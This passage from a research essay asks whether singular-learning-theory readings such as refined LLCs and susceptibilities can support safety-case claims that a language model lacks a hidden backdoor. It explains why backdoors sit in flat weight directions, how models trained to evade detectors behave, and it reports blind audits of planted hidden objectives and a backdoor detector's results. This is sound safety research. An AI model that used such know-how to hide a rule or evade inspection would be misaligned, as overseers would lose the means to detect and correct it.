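An estimate at the published settings would not reveal this. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, each weight moves by about 0.06, and the error is the square of a product of two such small numbers, so the joint reading would be about 0.0003. Lowering γ to 1 and raising nβ to 10,000 would bring it to about 0.41, but in a real network, such a weak pull towards the trained weights would let the sampler move far from them.

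Ji and colleagues found strong redundancy among the eight attention heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B. Zeroing all eight together did far more damage than the total from zeroing each one separately. The heads still did not have readings of zero. Their separate estimates averaged about 0.52 and added up to 4.14, and the joint estimate was 3.90.

The joint estimate was lower than the sum, as Ji and colleagues predicted. They prove that if the loss is quadratic, the joint estimate for a group can never exceed the sum of its members' estimates. If every member has an estimate of zero, so does the group. The pair a and b is an exception only because its loss is not quadratic. In the small region that Ji and colleagues sampled, the loss was almost exactly quadratic, so a joint estimate could not have revealed a perfect backup. In the real heads, changes in the summed curvature correlated with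 changes in the summed effects of single ablations (0.71), but hardly at all with changes in the effect of the joint ablation (0.03).

A researcher would also have to choose which components to free together. Pythia-1B has 144 components, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Checking all the pairs might not be enough. In a made-up extension of the example, f = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c), any one of the three weights is sufficient, and every pair has a coefficient of zero, as each single weight does.

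Another option is to disable the suspected backup before measuring. With b set to 0, the output is a, the loss is (a − 1)², and the coefficient of a is 1/2. Ji and colleagues' theory allows for this, because its loss can include the network's responses to interventions as well as its ordinary predictions. Two networks with the same ordinary predictions may respond differently to an intervention, so the extended loss constrains the weights more tightly. But the researcher must already suspect which component is the backup, and then it is simpler to ablate both components together, which shows the output's fall from 1 to 0 directly.

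### Tokens that pull a weight one way

A susceptibility can also be zero for a token that a component strongly affects. The invented head from the earlier sections has one weight, v, with a trained value of 0. The training loss rises by 5v², and the localized posterior is a bell curve with a variance of 1/600. Suppose the loss on some token is 3v plus a constant.

The slope adds nothing to the covariance because the draws are symmetric around zero. So this token and an unaffected one get the same value, +0.00014, once a researcher subtracts the head's mean over all tokens. Yet moving v to −0.5 lowers the token's loss by 1.5, making it about 4.5 times as probable.

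Slopes like this are normal, since training makes them cancel only on average. A real posterior is not perfectly symmetric, so the reading for such a token would usually be small but not exactly zero. Its sign would depend on the posterior's asymmetry, so it would not indicate expression or suppression.

A different observable would solve this problem. Baker and colleagues use the component's rise in loss, but their definition of susceptibility allows any function of the weights. If we use the weight v itself, the result is −Cov(v, 3v) = −0.005, which correctly shows that more of this token would push v downwards. The drawback is the amount of output, since a single head in Pythia-1B has about 2.1 million weights and each would need its own value for every token.

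An option that needs less computation is the variance of the token's loss over the component's draws, which is 9/600 = 0.015 here and zero for an unaffected token. It adds almost no computation because the sampler has already produced the losses. It would show that the head matters for the token, but not whether the head helps to predict it.

### Responses that add up to little

The susceptibility to a dataset is an average over its tokens, so positive and negative readings can cancel. Baker and colleagues added up the per-token readings of two first-layer heads on about 163,000 tokens of GitHub code:

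| Head | Positive readings | Negative readings | Net | Total, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:0 | +171,561 | −145,342 | +26,219 | 316,903 |
| 0:1 | +139,458 | −205,255 | −65,797 | 344,713 |

Head 0:0 had a susceptibility of only 0.016 to the GitHub code dataset, but its per-token readings have an average size of 1.9, almost as large as those of head 0:1, the head that stood out on code. 92% of that size cancels when the readings are summed. Some of the 1.9 comes from the pattern that is nearly uniform across heads, so it overstates what is specific to head 0:0. Even so, the small total is evidence only that the positive and negative readings nearly balance on GitHub code, not that the head hardly responds to it.

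The cancellation is complete on the training data, so even the heads that matter most have zero susceptibility to it. Baker and colleagues point out that a dataset distributed much like the Pile should therefore give small susceptibilities. A near-zero reading on a broad mixture of web text may reflect the mixture's similarity to the training data more than what the head has learned.

A component can even have a susceptibility of zero to every token when the predictions of all those tokens depend on it. In the one-weight example, a token's susceptibility is zero if the curvature of its loss equals the training average. If every token's loss rises by 5v², every curvature equals the average and all the susceptibilities are zero (as long as only the component's weights move). A component that maintained something all predictions need equally would not show up in the response matrix, although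 its weight-refined LLC would be positive.

For datasets, the remedy is to look at the sizes of the per-token readings before averaging them. This requires an estimate of the noise, because noisy readings have a positive average size even if all the true values are zero. Repeating the sampling would provide one.

A component's responses to different patterns can still cancel in its reading on a single token. Gordon and colleagues compare each token to an impure light source that excites several modes of a material at once, so the reading sums the component's responses to several patterns. Suppose a component's response to one pattern contributes +0.4 to the reading for a closing bracket and its response to another contributes −0.4. The reading would be zero even though the component responds to both patterns. A token that follows only one of the patterns would reveal the response, but finding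 such a token requires knowing the patterns, and nobody can list them for real language.

Gordon and colleagues interpret a near-zero response to a mode as a sign that the model does not "understand" that pattern, as one would expect early in training. This is reasonable for modes, but researchers can measure only the readings for tokens, and a near-zero reading for a token does not support the same inference.

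### Strong effects with weak readings

The exact coefficient counts constrained directions, not how much each one matters. In Ji and colleagues' example of a model that outputs s × θ, the coefficient is 1/2 for any nonzero s. To extend the example, suppose head A has one constrained direction with s = 10 and head B has 200 separate constrained directions, each with s = 0.1. Their exact coefficients are 0.5 and 100. Ablating head A changes the predictions by 50 and ablating head B changes them by about 1, even though head A's coefficient is 200 times lower.

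Estimates at a moderate temperature depend on steepness and so partly correct for this. But they have their own problem when a model predicts something with great confidence. In an appendix, Baker and colleagues note that a material's magnetic susceptibility can be zero either because the material is insensitive to the field or because it is already saturated, so that a stronger field cannot align it further. Something similar can happen in a network.

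As an invented example, suppose only two next tokens are possible, and a head has a single weight that adds directly to the log-odds of the correct token. Without the head, the two tokens are equally likely. The table gives the weight-refined reading at nβ = 30 and γ = 300, with the KL divergence from the trained model as the loss.

| Head's contribution to the log-odds | Probability of the correct token | Reading | Change in predictions after ablation |
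|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.0096 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0000023 | 0.69 |

The head that has learned the pattern thoroughly has a reading about 4,000 times lower than the head that has half learned it. This is because the sampler moves the weight by only about 0.06, and changing the log-odds from 10 to 9.94 has almost no effect on the probability. Removing the head's whole contribution, however, lowers the probability to 50%.

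Components in real models may learn something and still give a reading of zero. In Pythia-1B, the total curvature of the components fell by a median factor of 9.4 during training, although the model was getting better at brackets, and then rose again late in training. One reason for the fall could be that the model's predictions became more confident, but Ji and colleagues do not test this. The susceptibilities that Hitchcock and colleagues measured in their percolation model also shrank towards zero during training.

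Patterns that are important but rare also give weak readings. Chen and Murfet found that LLC estimates are insensitive to weak modes, which helps to justify using the estimates during training but also implies that a model can learn a rare pattern without any visible effect on the estimate. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 on a pattern that occurs once in 100,000 tokens and no effect on anything else. Its curvature on the training data is 0.001, so at the same settings it contributes 0.00005 to the reading. On text containing only that pattern, it contributes 0.45. A data-refined coefficient can therefore recover rare structure if the researcher knows which pattern to collect. Raising nβ lowers the threshold for all patterns at once, but makes sampling harder.

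Scaling curvature, which matched ablation best in Pythia-1B, distinguishes the large effect from the small one in the s × θ example because it equals s². It still fails under saturation. For the head that contributes 10 to the log-odds, the scaling curvature is 0.0045, which predicts an ablation effect of about 0.002 instead of the actual 0.69. Measuring the log-odds directly would work better, since they change by the full amount of any disturbance however confident the model is, but it requires choosing which tokens to compare, and a real model has tens of thousands. Full ablation avoids that choice and shows the effect in this example, but it fails when another component compensates.

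### Data that do not use what a component has learned

In another example by Ji and colleagues, a component adds two signals to the residual stream. One depends on the position in the text and is multiplied by a weight a. The other depends on the context and is multiplied by a weight b. On a set of artificial strings, the context signal is always zero, so changing b has no effect and b adds nothing to the coefficient, however much it matters in natural text. If the component had only the context signal, its coefficient on those strings would be exactly zero.

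Ji and colleagues also show that, with the KL divergence as the loss, two datasets have the same exact coefficient if the frequency of every input in one is within a fixed factor of its frequency in the other. Inputs that occur in only one dataset can add or remove constraints. The exact coefficient therefore depends on which inputs are present, while an estimate also depends on how common they are.

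The choice of data made a large difference in Pythia-1B. Ji and colleagues measured the joint estimate for the eight first-layer heads on artificial bracket strings and on closing brackets in natural text:

| Training step | Artificial strings | Natural text |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.07 | 0.20 |
| 32,000 | 1.80 | 0.35 |
| 143,000 | 3.90 | 0.91 |

The fully trained model has a lower reading on natural text than it had on artificial strings about 6% of the way through training. Counting any reading below 1 as "not learned" would lead to opposite conclusions from the two datasets. The ranking of all 144 components also differed, with a correlation of 0.61 between the datasets. The natural text had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings, so some of the difference in ranking may be due to the particular texts.

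The susceptibility formula always measures a component's rise in loss on the training data, even when the probe data are different. Suppose moving v raises the loss on a probe text by 10v² but has no effect on the training loss. The exact data-refined LLC on the probe text is 1/2, but the susceptibility to that text is zero, because the component's rise in training loss is constant and the covariance of a constant with anything is zero. This could happen to a model that learned a skill in its original training and was then trained further on narrower data. If a researcher uses only the narrower data as the reference, the older skill has no effect on the training loss.

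A component that has learned something could also give a reading of zero by chance. For the per-token readings, Baker and colleagues ran four chains of 100 draws for each component, with 16 texts per batch and about 1,000 tokens per text, which is at most about 6.5 million tokens. A pattern that occurs once in ten million tokens might not appear in any batch.

Using more varied probe texts, and more varied reference texts for susceptibilities, reduces the risk of a zero reading for something a component has learned. This works best for skills that someone has thought of, because they can collect examples. A model might have learned to respond to a particular phrase that nobody knows to include.

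Wider probes do not help if the network stores information it never uses. Ji and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes decode a feature from a network's internal activity even though no later part of the network uses it, so disturbing the feature need not change the loss. For example, if a head writes which language a document is in to the residual stream, but no later layer reads it, the head's LLC, susceptibilities and ablation effect are zero on every dataset. A probe that reads the internal activity directly would still find the information.

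Probes have the opposite weakness, because they can find information that training did not put there. In Pythia-1B, a probe could recover the nesting depth of two-type bracket strings with an R² of 0.864 before training began (an R² of 1 would be perfect recovery). For the distance to the most recent open bracket, R² rose from 0.034 to 0.684 during training, so the model did learn to represent that distance. A probe result is therefore evidence of learning only if it improves on the result from the untrained network.

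Whether unused information counts as something the component has learned depends on the purpose of the claim. For claims about how the model behaves now, a head makes no difference if the rest of the model doesn't use its output. But the stored information may matter a great deal for claims about what a little further training could bring out, because later layers would only have to learn to use it.

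## Could these readings support a claim that a model lacks a particular structure?

A developer who wants to release a language model could write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Parts of it may not depend on what the model has learned, such as an argument that the model runs on a computer with no internet connection, or that a person approves every action. Other parts might rest on a claim that the model lacks something, such as a hidden rule for misbehaving.

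Researchers deliberately build models with such rules and call them sleeper agents. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the model behaves normally when its prompt gives the year as 2023 and follows a dangerous policy when the prompt gives 2024. Ordinary tests are a poor way to find such a rule because the model answers almost every prompt correctly. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), which compares tools for finding hidden rules, says that looking inside a model might make certification before release possible. Refined LLCs and susceptibilities are ways of looking inside, so a developer might hope to write that a team measured every component and none responded to the pattern.

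### Three claims of absence

That sentence could support claims of very different strength, and each stronger claim needs more premises.

| Claim | What must be true for low readings to support it |
|---|---|
| This component does not serve this pattern on these data | The reading tracks the true quantity, and the structure would raise that quantity |
| No component of the model serves this pattern on these data | Both of the above, and the researcher has covered every component and every combination that could share the work |
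| The model has no such structure on any input | All of the above, and the probe data exercise the structure |

For a susceptibility, "raise" means moving the reading away from zero in either direction.

A developer worried about sleeper agents needs a claim that covers every input, because whoever planted the rule also chose what triggers it. A low reading for one head is direct evidence only about that head.

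### What a clean reading is worth

A reading is clean if it falls below the level at which the researcher would flag the structure. Suppose that before measuring, the developer estimates a 20% chance that the model has the structure, and that the measurement falsely flags 10% of models without it.

Among 1,000 models in this position, the structure might be present in 200 and absent from 800, with 720 of the 800 giving clean readings. If the measurement has a sensitivity of 70%, it misses 60 of the 200, so 60 of the 780 models with clean readings (8%) have the structure. If the sensitivity is 30%, it misses 140, so 140 of the 860 models with clean readings (16%) have the structure. In that case, a clean result from a full set of measurements lowers the developer's estimate of the probability that the structure is present only from 20% to 16%.

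At a sensitivity of 10%, a clean reading would leave the probability that the model has the structure at 20%, because the measurement would flag models with and without the structure equally often. Lowering it to 1% would take a sensitivity of about 96%. Reducing false alarms helps much less. At a sensitivity of 70%, removing every false alarm would only lower the probability from 7.7% to 7.0%.

The sensitivity depends on the premises in the table. For the claim about every input, the measurement properly detects the structure only if the probe data exercise it, the researcher has measured the component or group that carries it, the structure raises the true quantity there, and the reading reflects the rise. Suppose each premise has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold. All four hold 66% of the time, and false alarms in models that do have the structure bring the sensitivity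 to 69%. If each premise has a 70% chance, the sensitivity is 32%. Someone can therefore be fairly confident in each premise and still learn little from a clean reading.

A second measurement helps if its misses are independent of the first one's. Two clean readings from independent measurements, each with a sensitivity of 70%, would lower the probability that the structure is present from 20% to about 3%. But refined LLCs, susceptibilities and ablations of single components can all miss the same structure for the same reason, for example when another component backs up the one being measured. If the second method misses everything the first misses, its clean reading adds nothing.

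### Hidden rules and flat directions

Even the claim about a single component rests on uncertain premises. In Pythia-1B, the ranking of components by estimated LLC agreed moderately with ablation on artificial strings and barely at all on natural text. A researcher also needs readings from components that lack the structure to set the threshold in a principled way. Nobody appears to have published such a baseline for either measurement, so the 10% false-alarm rate used above is a guess, like the sensitivity.

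Redundancy and very confident predictions can keep a reading low although a component has learned something. For structures that someone has deliberately hidden, there is a further reason to expect low readings. It comes from work on backdoors, which are planted rules that make a model misbehave when a trigger appears in its input. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, argue as follows:

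1. Some directions in weight space are steep for the loss on ordinary inputs, and others are nearly flat.
2. A small step in a steep direction changes the model's ordinary predictions. A backdoor that relied on steep directions would therefore damage ordinary performance, and standard tests would probably catch it.
3. A backdoor that survives standard tests must therefore sit mainly in flat directions.

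They confirmed the prediction in a toy model, and they accept that real backdoors will not keep entirely to the flat directions.

They did not apply the argument to refined LLCs or component susceptibilities, but it suggests that both would be nearly unable to detect a well-hidden rule. Like any rare pattern, the rule would barely change the weight-refined reading on the training data, although a data-refined reading on text that triggers the rule would detect it.

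The susceptibility does worse, because it depends on the component's rise in *training* loss and so stays small even if you have the triggered text to measure it on. Suppose a weight v has no effect on ordinary text, the loss on triggered text rises by 10v², and triggered text makes up 0.1% of the training data. With the small transformer's settings (nβ = 30 and γ = 300), the susceptibility to a triggered token is about 125 times smaller than the susceptibility to a token whose loss rises equally steeply in the earlier one-weight example, where the weight also mattered for ordinary text.

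The difficulty comes from what the susceptibility measures, not from the sampler, which explores flat directions more freely than steep ones. At the same settings, the variance of the draws is eleven times as large in a flat direction as in one of curvature 100. A different calculation on the same draws might therefore detect the rule, and Keenan and colleagues built their detector this way.

### The price of covering every combination

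To claim that *no* component serves a pattern, a researcher has to measure all of them. Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost for one checkpoint grows as

m · C · (T + k·F),

where m is the number of components, C the number of draws (about 100), T the cost of a training step, k the number of probe datasets and F the cost of running the model once on a batch of data. They measured all 384 attention heads for about $2,000 in Pythia-410M and about $5,000 in Pythia-1.4B, which has the same number of heads.

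Sampling costs about $13 per head in the larger model. Its 384 heads form 73,536 pairs and 9.4 million triples. If a pair or triple costs as much to sample as a single head, measuring every pair would cost about $957,000, and measuring every triple would cost about $122 million. These figures exclude the MLPs, and the model is much smaller than the ones whose safety people worry about most.

Baker and colleagues mention preliminary work suggesting that a researcher could measure far fewer heads in a large model without losing signal. Because the heads respond alike to most text, a sample of them will reveal the main patterns. But a sample can't show that the model lacks a hidden rule, because the rule could be in one of the skipped heads.

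A claim of absence doesn't need to specify where the structure would be, so a researcher could cover every combination of components in one measurement by freeing all the weights and taking a data-refined LLC for the whole network. But the reading would never be near zero, because the model also uses everything else it has learned about language to predict the probe text. If the whole network gives a reading of 500 and the structure adds 0.5, the researcher would need to know the reading without the structure to within about 0.1% to tell whether the structure is there.

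Comparing the model with a trusted earlier version could supply that baseline, at least for rules the model learned during later training. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* describes a similar idea for sparse autoencoders, called a crosscoder, which learns its features jointly from a base model and its fine-tuned version. The comparison would support only the weaker claim that later training added no such structure, but that claim would still be useful if the developer had good reason to trust the base model.

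### Triggers that nobody thought to include

Adding data takes much less compute than adding combinations of components. In Baker and colleagues' formula, more probe datasets only increase k, and a training step usually takes about as much compute as three runs of the model. Going from one probe dataset to thirteen would therefore take about four times as much compute.

Ordinary text, however varied, is unlikely to contain a trigger that someone chose to be rare. Trying every possible trigger also soon becomes impractical. The small transformer's vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, but that allows 25 million triggers of two tokens and 125 billion of three. A trigger can also be a condition that no list of suspicious phrases would cover. Keenan and colleagues tested a model whose prompts begin with a short biography of the user, and which turns hostile if the biography indicates that the user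 is a software engineer.

Someone can also plant such a rule with little data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), which studies models secretly trained to favour a particular person or institution, cites evidence that poisoning a web-scale training set is practical at modest cost and that backdoors in language models need very few examples. A search of the training data could therefore easily miss those examples.

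Some tools can detect a hidden rule even when its trigger was absent from the data used to fit them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) fitted linear probes to the internal activity of sleeper agents, using a small labelled set of prompts that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The probes still picked out the prompts that would set off the rule. This suggests that a rule can leave a trace that generalises beyond particular examples. But the probe scores one prompt at a time, so it cannot flag a prompt that nobody has run. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, nobody yet knows whether such probes would work on models trained adversarially to deceive.

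### Tests on planted structures

Estimating a measurement's sensitivity requires models known to contain a particular structure. Researchers usually plant a structure in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it.

Anthropic, an AI company, ran a test of this kind on a language model that its researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. The objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, including things users would not want. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model with different levels of access to it and its training data. The researchers graded each team's report by whether it uncovered the objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* states that methods based on sparse autoencoders can recover a hidden objective under this protocol, while asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

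Finding a trace of the objective is not always enough. In a later replication, Anthropic produced a model whose objective was not exposed by questioning it from outside, and the researchers found a relevant feature inside it. They did not run an auditing game on this model, and they say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team work out the hidden goal.

No published study appears to have run a blind test like this on refined LLCs or component susceptibilities, though a few experiments come close. We therefore don't know whether the sensitivity of these measures is closer to 70% or to 30%.

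The curly-bracket experiment in *Patterning* produced a new group of tokens on the susceptibility map. Wang and Murfet describe this kind of result as a crux, because the method works only if susceptibilities respond to internal structure. This is a single success, and the researchers had planted the pattern themselves and knew where to look for it.

The induction experiment gives some idea of how a reading varies with the amount of structure. When the strong induction tokens were removed from the loss, almost no induction heads formed, yet the induction direction still accounted for 0.98% of the variance. Quadrupling the weight of those tokens often produced more heads than normal but a lower share of the variance. Each share comes from a single model, so the differences may be partly noise. Still, the results suggest that a share of 0.98% does not quite mean zero induction heads and that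 a lower share does not always mean fewer heads, which would complicate setting a threshold.

Another test used a planted rule to check data attribution, the task of finding which training examples caused a behaviour. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes an image classifier with a backdoor. The researchers added a small black-and-white grid to the corner of 1% of the training images, 50 from each of ten classes, and gave each of these images the label of the next class. The backdoor worked almost perfectly, and accuracy on normal images was unchanged. Attribution methods based on influence functions, close relatives of susceptibilities, did poorly at finding the training images responsible. This shows that a method of this family can fail to trace a strong behaviour to its cause, although the paper proposes a rival method and doesn't test component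 susceptibilities.

The most relevant positive result comes from Keenan and colleagues, who used draws from the localized posterior to decide whether a model had produced an output by its normal processing or by a backdoor. They assume that the investigator has the trained weights and a small set of trusted inputs, but no training data. The procedure is:

1. Draw weight settings near the trained weights with SGLD, using the loss on the trusted inputs.
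2. At every draw, record the loss on each trusted input. Record the loss on the new input as well, treating the model's own answer as the correct one.
3. Calculate how strongly the new input's losses correlate with those of each trusted input across the draws.
4. Average these correlations, and flag the new input if the average is low.

If the model handles two inputs with the same mechanism, disturbing that mechanism should change both losses together. A triggered input depends on weights that the trusted inputs don't use, so its loss should vary independently of theirs.

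They tested this on language models with planted backdoors and measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one.

| Backdoor | Best rival detector | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed phrase, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
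| Trained to hide from detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The fixed-phrase rows are for the most heavily trained models. All the rival detectors use the model's internal activity. If the scores for clean and triggered prompts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.982 corresponds to a sensitivity of about 95% at a false-alarm rate of 10%, which would be good enough for many purposes.

The detector did much worse on rare rules. Keenan and colleagues also tested image classifiers, using a rating from 0 to 1 on which a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. Their best detector for inputs arriving one at a time averaged 0.93 when 5% of the training images were poisoned. At 0.1% it averaged 0.63, against 0.59 for the best rival. They also set each detector's threshold where it gave the highest rating. An investigator who doesn't know which inputs are triggered couldn't do that. So sensitivity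 may be lowest for rules that are hardest to find in other ways.

These results are good evidence that draws from the localized posterior contain information about hidden rules. They don't show that a susceptibility would reveal the same rules, because the detector compares the losses on two inputs and doesn't use a component's rise in loss. The detector also scores inputs, so we would expect normal scores on a million ordinary prompts from a clean model, and also from a model with a hidden rule if none of those prompts triggered it. The detector is therefore better suited to a safety case that relies on monitoring the model in use, where the triggering prompt eventually arrives, than to one that claims the rule is absent.

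A proper test of the refined readings would have to be fairly large. If a measurement flagged the structure in all of ten planted models, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 74% (the lower limit at 95% confidence). Bringing the developer's 20% down to 1% would take a sensitivity of at least 96%, and to show that, the measurement would have to flag the structure in all of about 80 planted models. At $5,000 each, the readings alone would cost about $400,000 for models the size of Pythia-1.4B. The result would apply only to structures similar to the planted ones.

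### What the researchers claim for safety

Timaeus and its collaborators have not claimed that their readings can certify that anything is absent from a model. In its launch announcement, Timaeus said it expected to create "understanding-based evals", tests that draw on an understanding of how a model works. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, made the general case for understanding by analogy with steam engines, whose disasters people learned to prevent only once they understood the machines scientifically. *SLT for AI Safety* similarly argues that people can hardly align what they do not understand, and that they do not yet understand deep learning.

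Timaeus's more specific plans for 2025 included two projects with the UK's AI Security Institute. One was to find out whether singular learning theory could distinguish a model that passes a test by memorizing from one that passes by generalizing. The other was to study how far anyone could compress a model's weights, which affects how easily someone could steal them. Timaeus also described projects to predict how vulnerable a model is to jailbreaks, malicious fine-tuning and backdoor insertion. It hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for frontier models within six to twelve months.

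Most of these aims are about matters of degree, such as how deeply training has fixed a behaviour or how easily someone could undo it. A reading could be useful for them even if it only ranks models correctly. A claim that a model lacks a structure is harder to support, because it depends on what a low value means.

The other half of the programme changes models through their training data. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), the position paper behind it, argues that most current alignment techniques already work by shaping the training distribution, and so indirectly shape a model's internal structure. The reward-model experiment by Wang and colleagues is the most practical result so far. They use stylistic bias as a test, reasoning that people who cannot control something so simple have little reason to expect to control anything more consequential. The experiment succeeds if behaviour measurably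 changes, so its result does not depend on interpreting a low reading.

Researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team founded the organisation Resolution in 2026. They write that singular learning theory "cannot itself provide the full picture". It might show when and where to intervene in training, but not which behaviour to aim for. They want principled reasons to expect that good behaviour observed under controlled conditions will continue elsewhere, but say they know of no approach that is highly likely to provide them.

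### Doubts about evidence from inside a model

One objection applies to most attempts to assure safety by inspection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* holds that probing cannot support causal claims, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. A claim of absence has the reverse problem, since a probe that finds nothing may be unable to read the form in which the model stores the information. The survey answers, based on the sleeper-agent probes, that detection doesn't require a causal explanation. An auditor can therefore use a probe to raise alarms without knowing why it works. This is a good defence of using probes for detection, but an auditor still needs to know why a probe raised no alarm before treating that as evidence of absence.

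Another objection is that someone may train a model to pass inspection. Keenan and colleagues cite work in which attackers hid a backdoor from detectors that use internal activity, and their own results confirm that such detectors become less reliable on a model trained this way. Their method still worked on that model, but the training targeted differences in activity, not the correlations between losses that their method uses. It isn't clear how well the method would work against an attacker who knew about it. They also suggest combining it with detectors that need less compute.

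Network size is a third source of doubt. Keenan and colleagues think a full explanation of a large network's mechanisms is out of reach for now, so they aim instead to flag unusual mechanisms, which doesn't require explaining them. A safety case could similarly claim that detectors would catch the rule when it fired.

Ablation and sparse autoencoders also have difficulty showing that a structure is absent. Ablating a head won't reveal a triggered behaviour on prompts that lack the trigger. Searching all pairs of components multiplies the compute needed, as it does for susceptibilities, although each ablation takes much less. A sparse autoencoder may have no feature for the structure, or may have one that nobody recognises. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* notes that nobody had systematically evaluated crosscoders for detecting backdoors, even though this is one of their most attractive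 uses. Auditors have at least tried sparse autoencoders on planted objectives in blind tests, but there is no comparable record for refined LLCs and susceptibilities.

### Arguing from the training data

A developer could also argue that a structure is absent by showing that nothing in the training data would have produced it. Resolution's founders describe something similar when they write that a very complete theory of deep learning would trivially solve some alignment problems, because it would make it possible to rule out certain outcomes from the training data and the optimisation process. They say they are not aiming for a theory that complete.

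This argument relies on premises about the data instead of premises about the readings. The developer doesn't need to know whether a measurement would have flagged the structure, but must know every kind of example that could produce it and show that the training set contains none. If the structure is a rule that depends on a secret phrase, this is about as hard as finding the phrase. It may be easier for a common skill, and susceptibilities could help by identifying the examples that support the skill.

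The induction experiment in *Patterning* is a small test of the idea. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to choose which tokens to remove, and almost no induction heads formed after they removed them. But tokens with weaker scores on the induction direction still counted in the loss, so the experiment did not remove every example that could have taught induction.
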